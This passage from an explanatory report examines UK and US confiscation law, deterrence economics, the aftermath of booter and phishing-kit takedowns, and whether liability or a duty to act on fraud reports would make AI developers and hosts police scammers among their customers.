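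The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* strengthened confiscation from June 29. Courts can now find that a defendant has a criminal lifestyle after three offenses for profit in the same proceedings instead of four, and the offenses count even if he intended to profit but didn't. *Amount to be paid under a confiscation order* (2026), a Home Office circular, describes a new section that formalizes how courts deal with hidden assets. The act also makes it the courts' main objective to take away the defendant's benefit "so far as within the defendant's means", according to 7BR's *The Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026). An order for money the defendant doesn't have achieves little.

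### Taking money without a conviction

Part 5 of POCA lets the authorities take the proceeds of crime without a conviction. They usually have to show that the money more likely than not came from unlawful conduct, or that somebody intended to use it for such conduct. Magistrates can order the forfeiture of cash, money in bank accounts, cryptocurrency and some valuables, and the High Court can order the recovery of other property. This is the part of POCA most likely to hurt the Telegram seller. If the seller keeps money at a British exchange, the police can ask a court to forfeit it without arresting the seller or proving who the seller is.

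The Leeds host has little to fear from Part 5 over a single fee, because the power to forfeit money in accounts applies only to sums of £1,000 or more.

### Sums ordered and sums collected

The Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026) gives these figures for England, Wales and Northern Ireland:

| Year to March 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Confiscation orders imposed | £367.3 million |
| Collected under confiscation orders, old and new | £150.9 million |
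| Collected by forfeiting cash, accounts and other assets | £155.9 million |
| Collected under civil recovery orders | £38.5 million |
| Total collected | £345.3 million |
| Paid to victims out of confiscated money | £26.1 million |

The money collected under confiscation orders was 41% of the amount courts imposed. Some of it came from orders made years earlier, so 41% isn't the collection rate for new orders. The total recovered rose 20% from the previous year, mainly because the authorities forfeited more money from bank accounts and recovered more through the High Court.

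Fraud cases produced £34.5 million in confiscation and £39.0 million in forfeitures, according to the department's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026). The total, £73.5 million, is about a twelfth of what UK victims lost to investment fraud alone in calendar 2025.

Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025) puts the debt from unpaid orders at £2.8 billion, almost half of it interest on old orders over hidden assets. Officials thought they could recover only £207 million, or 7%. The campaign group also found that the state permanently recovers barely £1 for every £4 it freezes, although some of the frozen money will turn out to be lawful.

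The Phantom Secure case shows the same problem in the United States. A judge ordered its chief executive to forfeit $80 million. *Millions in Assets of Encrypted Telecommunications Criminal Enterprise Seized in Singapore* (2020), a press release from federal prosecutors in San Diego, announced two years after his guilty plea that Singapore had returned $3.97 million. The government may have collected more, because he had also agreed to give up tens of millions of dollars in other assets, including houses, gold coins and a Lamborghini.

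### Probability times loss

A penalty deters only if the supplier thinks it might have to pay. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss, so a 10% chance of losing $1 million is an expected penalty of $100,000.

Suppose the Telegram seller has 300 subscribers paying $200 a month, or $720,000 a year. Say the police have a 1% chance each year of catching the seller, who would then lose that year's income and spend five years in prison. If the seller would pay $2 million to avoid prison, the total loss is $2.72 million and the expected penalty is $27,200, about two weeks' income. Doubling the prison sentence would add only $20,000 to the expected penalty, whereas raising the chance of capture to 10% would add about $245,000. The expected penalty would equal the seller's annual income only if the chance of capture reached about 26%.

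Confiscation alone cannot deter the seller. If the only risk is having to give back the $720,000, selling the tool is profitable on average unless confiscation is certain.

An American AI company, by contrast, might have a customer who spends $40,000 a month and whom it suspects of romance scams. If half of that is profit, the account earns the company $240,000 a year. A conviction might cost it $50 million in legal fees, damages and lost business, so a chance of conviction of about 0.5% is enough to outweigh a year's profit from the account. These figures are invented, but realistic ones would give the same contrast. The company has a known address, assets that a court can reach and honest customers who might leave, and it earns only a small share of its income from scammers.

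But the company may still keep the account open. If it only provides ordinary service, its lawyers might put the chance of conviction at 0.1% because of *Smith & Wesson*, which makes the expected penalty $50,000. The company can ignore the law if its lawyers think its conduct isn't a crime, whereas the offshore seller can ignore it because it probably won't be caught.

In a 2013 review of deterrence research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin also found much more consistent evidence of deterrence from a higher chance of arrest than from longer sentences. Most of this research concerns street crime in countries with working police forces, so it provides little evidence about a foreign vendor whom nobody is looking for.

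Some sellers don't seem to weigh the risk. Ollie Holman, the student who sold phishing kits, kept supporting them for seven months after his first arrest, although police had seized his devices. The Crown Prosecution Service said after his sentencing that it would also seek to confiscate his earnings.

### What happened when police closed rented attack services

The best evidence on shutting down criminal suppliers comes from "booters", websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. Like phishing kits, booters let unskilled customers commit a technical crime for a few dollars a month.

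Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two rounds of seizures by American, British and Dutch police. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters that police could target, about half of those operating. In May 2023 it seized 13 more, mostly from booters that had returned after the first round. The researchers worked with the police, so they could count visits to the seized addresses. They also compared weekly attack numbers from four sources with the numbers expected from the trend and the time of year.

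| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20-40% | No clear fall |
| How long the fall lasted | About six weeks | Not applicable |

Even the first fall may not have been entirely due to the seizures, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

The individual businesses suffered lasting damage. Almost half of the first 48 never returned, and those that did attracted 80-90% fewer visitors. But the number of attacks recovered. The two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds, and smaller new ones appeared. The seizures ruined some sellers but displaced the trade, as their customers, or new ones, bought attacks elsewhere. About a quarter of visitors to the seized sites tried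 more than one of them, which suggests that many already knew where else to go.

The operators also learned from the seizures. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where the FBI could easily take them over, fell from 88% in the first round to 69% in the second.

An earlier study, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), is less encouraging. It used traffic data from an internet exchange and two network operators to examine the FBI's seizure of 15 booters in 2018. Traffic to the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify attacks fell immediately, but the study found no significant effect on the traffic reaching victims or on the number of attacks.

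Other measures targeted customers or payments. Vu and colleagues review a British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search ads telling people looking for booters that using them was illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the ads stopped. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and their revenue dropped significantly until they switched to cryptocurrency. Police also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. Forum users talk more about the risk of arrest than they did five years earlier.

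Warnings probably work better on booter customers than they would on fraudsters. Police believe that many booter customers are minors, and some of them think that renting an attack is legal. A scam crew in Cambodia knows that fraud is a crime, and an advertisement is unlikely to deter it.

Customers of criminal marketplaces also move between rivals. When police closed AlphaBay, a large dark web market, many of its users moved to Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. Displacement helped the police in that case because they had chosen where the customers would go.

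### After LabHost and Lighthouse

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of phishing after the police closed LabHost in 2024 or after Google's court order against Lighthouse in November 2025. Google said that most of Lighthouse's web addresses went offline. This shows that the order disrupted the service, but it doesn't show that people received fewer scam texts.

Some evidence suggests that Lighthouse's rivals had plenty of capacity. In roughly the five months after Lighthouse went down, Google detected 1.59 million web addresses that it linked to Outsider. But Outsider had been running since at least July 2023, and there is no earlier count for comparison, so the figure doesn't show that Lighthouse's customers moved there.

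The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, supports the Outsider suit but doubts that it will change much. That seems about right. If phishing kits behave like booters, a single action will hurt the kit's owner and reduce fraud briefly. Even a six-week fall in fraud is worth having when a kit has hundreds of thousands of victims. LabHost's closure may have had more effect than most, because police sent 800 of its users a video showing them that they had been identified.

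### How lawful suppliers respond

A lawful supplier can reduce its risk by checking who its customers are, asking resellers to do the same, and watching for signs of fraud. These checks should prevent some fraud even if no supplier is ever prosecuted, because a fraud crew that loses its account every week has to keep finding new identities and payment cards.

But liability can also make suppliers refuse too many people. A customer who pays $20 a month might bring in $120 of profit a year, so closing a suspicious account is cheaper than paying a reviewer for three hours to find out whether the customer is honest. An honest customer whose account is closed may lose years of work or access to a service that a business depends on. The people most likely to suffer are those whom a fraud classifier would flag as unusual, such as security researchers who study scams, people without standard identity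 documents, and customers in countries where many scammers live.

Stricter laws could also discourage developers from publishing model weights, which they can't withdraw afterwards. If legislators made developers liable for any fraud later committed with their models, the safest response would be to keep the weights private. That would stop some misuse, but it would also deprive universities and small companies of models they can study and adapt, and criminals would still have the weights already released.

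Current law gives developers little reason to withhold model weights. A developer that publishes weights for free takes no fee, so it has no tainted money to launder. In the United States, learning about fraud after the release doesn't make the release a crime. The main risk is in England, where the *Serious Crime Act 2007* covers someone who believes that a release will help with at least one future fraud. The Act's reasonableness defense should protect an ordinary release, but perhaps not the release of a model advertised as having its safeguards against fraud removed. There appears to be no public evidence that a developer has withheld weights because of racketeering or money-laundering law.

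### Whether monitoring makes suppliers guilty

Slaughter and May's objection that POCA gives companies a reason not to look for problems also applies in the United States. Two developers might each have 1,000 scammers among their customers. The first does no monitoring and doesn't know about any of them. The second finds 900 and closes 850 of their accounts within a day, but leaves the other 50 open for a month because it is short of reviewers. The second developer has prevented far more fraud, but only it has files on those 50 accounts proving that it knowingly served criminals.

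Terry Honeycutt's case seems to support the worry. He noticed "edgy looking folks" buying the iodine product and phoned the police to ask whether it could be used to make methamphetamine. An officer said it could and advised him to stop selling it if the sales made him uncomfortable. The store sold more than 20,000 bottles over three years. A judge later sentenced him to five years in prison, and his phone call must have been damaging evidence.

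But the call was damaging because the sales continued. If he had stopped selling, it would have been the best evidence in his favor. He might have been in trouble even if he had never asked, because the offenses also covered sellers who had reason to believe that customers would make drugs. The store sold up to 12 bottles at a time, although one bottle could purify 500 gallons of water.

American law gives suppliers two further reasons not to avoid checking how customers use their products. Knowledge alone rarely makes an ordinary seller guilty, so the second developer's 50 files wouldn't be enough without evidence that it wanted to help the scammers. And under *Global-Tech*, a company that already believes a customer is a scammer can't avoid liability by refusing to confirm it. That rule doesn't cover the first developer, which has never looked and so may not believe anything about any particular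 account. American law therefore discourages companies from ending their monitoring after a warning but gives them little reason to start it.

The worry is more serious in the UK, where suspicion can be enough. Asking the National Crime Agency for consent is impractical for small fees, and it wouldn't protect the second developer from a charge of assisting fraud if a senior manager knew about the 50 open accounts. The manager would do better to suspend accounts automatically once a reviewer confirms the fraud, and let customers appeal afterwards. That costs very little compared with reviewing the accounts.

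So monitoring is dangerous mainly for a company that pays to detect fraud but not to act on it. Ignorance still protects the first developer more than it should, and neither country's racketeering or laundering laws correct that.

### A duty to act on reports

Legislators could instead require suppliers to respond to detailed reports of fraud within a fixed time. British ministers can already create duties for AI services under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content, and they can lose their protection from liability if they know about the content and don't act promptly.

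Breaching such a duty would bring a smaller penalty than a criminal conviction, but a much more certain one. Suppose a regulator fines a host £10,000 for ignoring a report that names victims and includes screenshots, and catches 80% of the hosts that do this. The expected penalty is £8,000. For a criminal conviction costing £500,000 with a 1% chance, it is only £5,000. The regulator wouldn't have to prove what anybody believed, and the host would know exactly what it had to do.

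The duty would need safeguards, because a business could send false reports about a rival, and a stalker could use one to get a victim's account closed. A supplier should be able to reject a vague report, and the customer should get a quick appeal. It would also help to protect suppliers that monitor voluntarily, so that a company that finds a scammer and closes the account within the deadline can't be charged for the days it took. Otherwise the first developer could still avoid most of its obligations by making it hard to send it a report.

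A duty to act on reports would be very effective against the host with 40 abuse reports and the developer that takes a month to close an account. But it would have almost no effect on the misuse of published weights, because a scammer who runs a model on their own computer has no account to close.

It wouldn't reach the Telegram seller directly either, but authorities can go after the services the seller needs. Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes new British powers to suspend web addresses and internet addresses linked to serious crime. Authorities have to use these powers carefully, because one internet address can serve hundreds of unrelated websites. Payment companies can also close sellers' accounts, as PayPal did with booters. A determined seller will find replacements, but will lose time and customers with each change.
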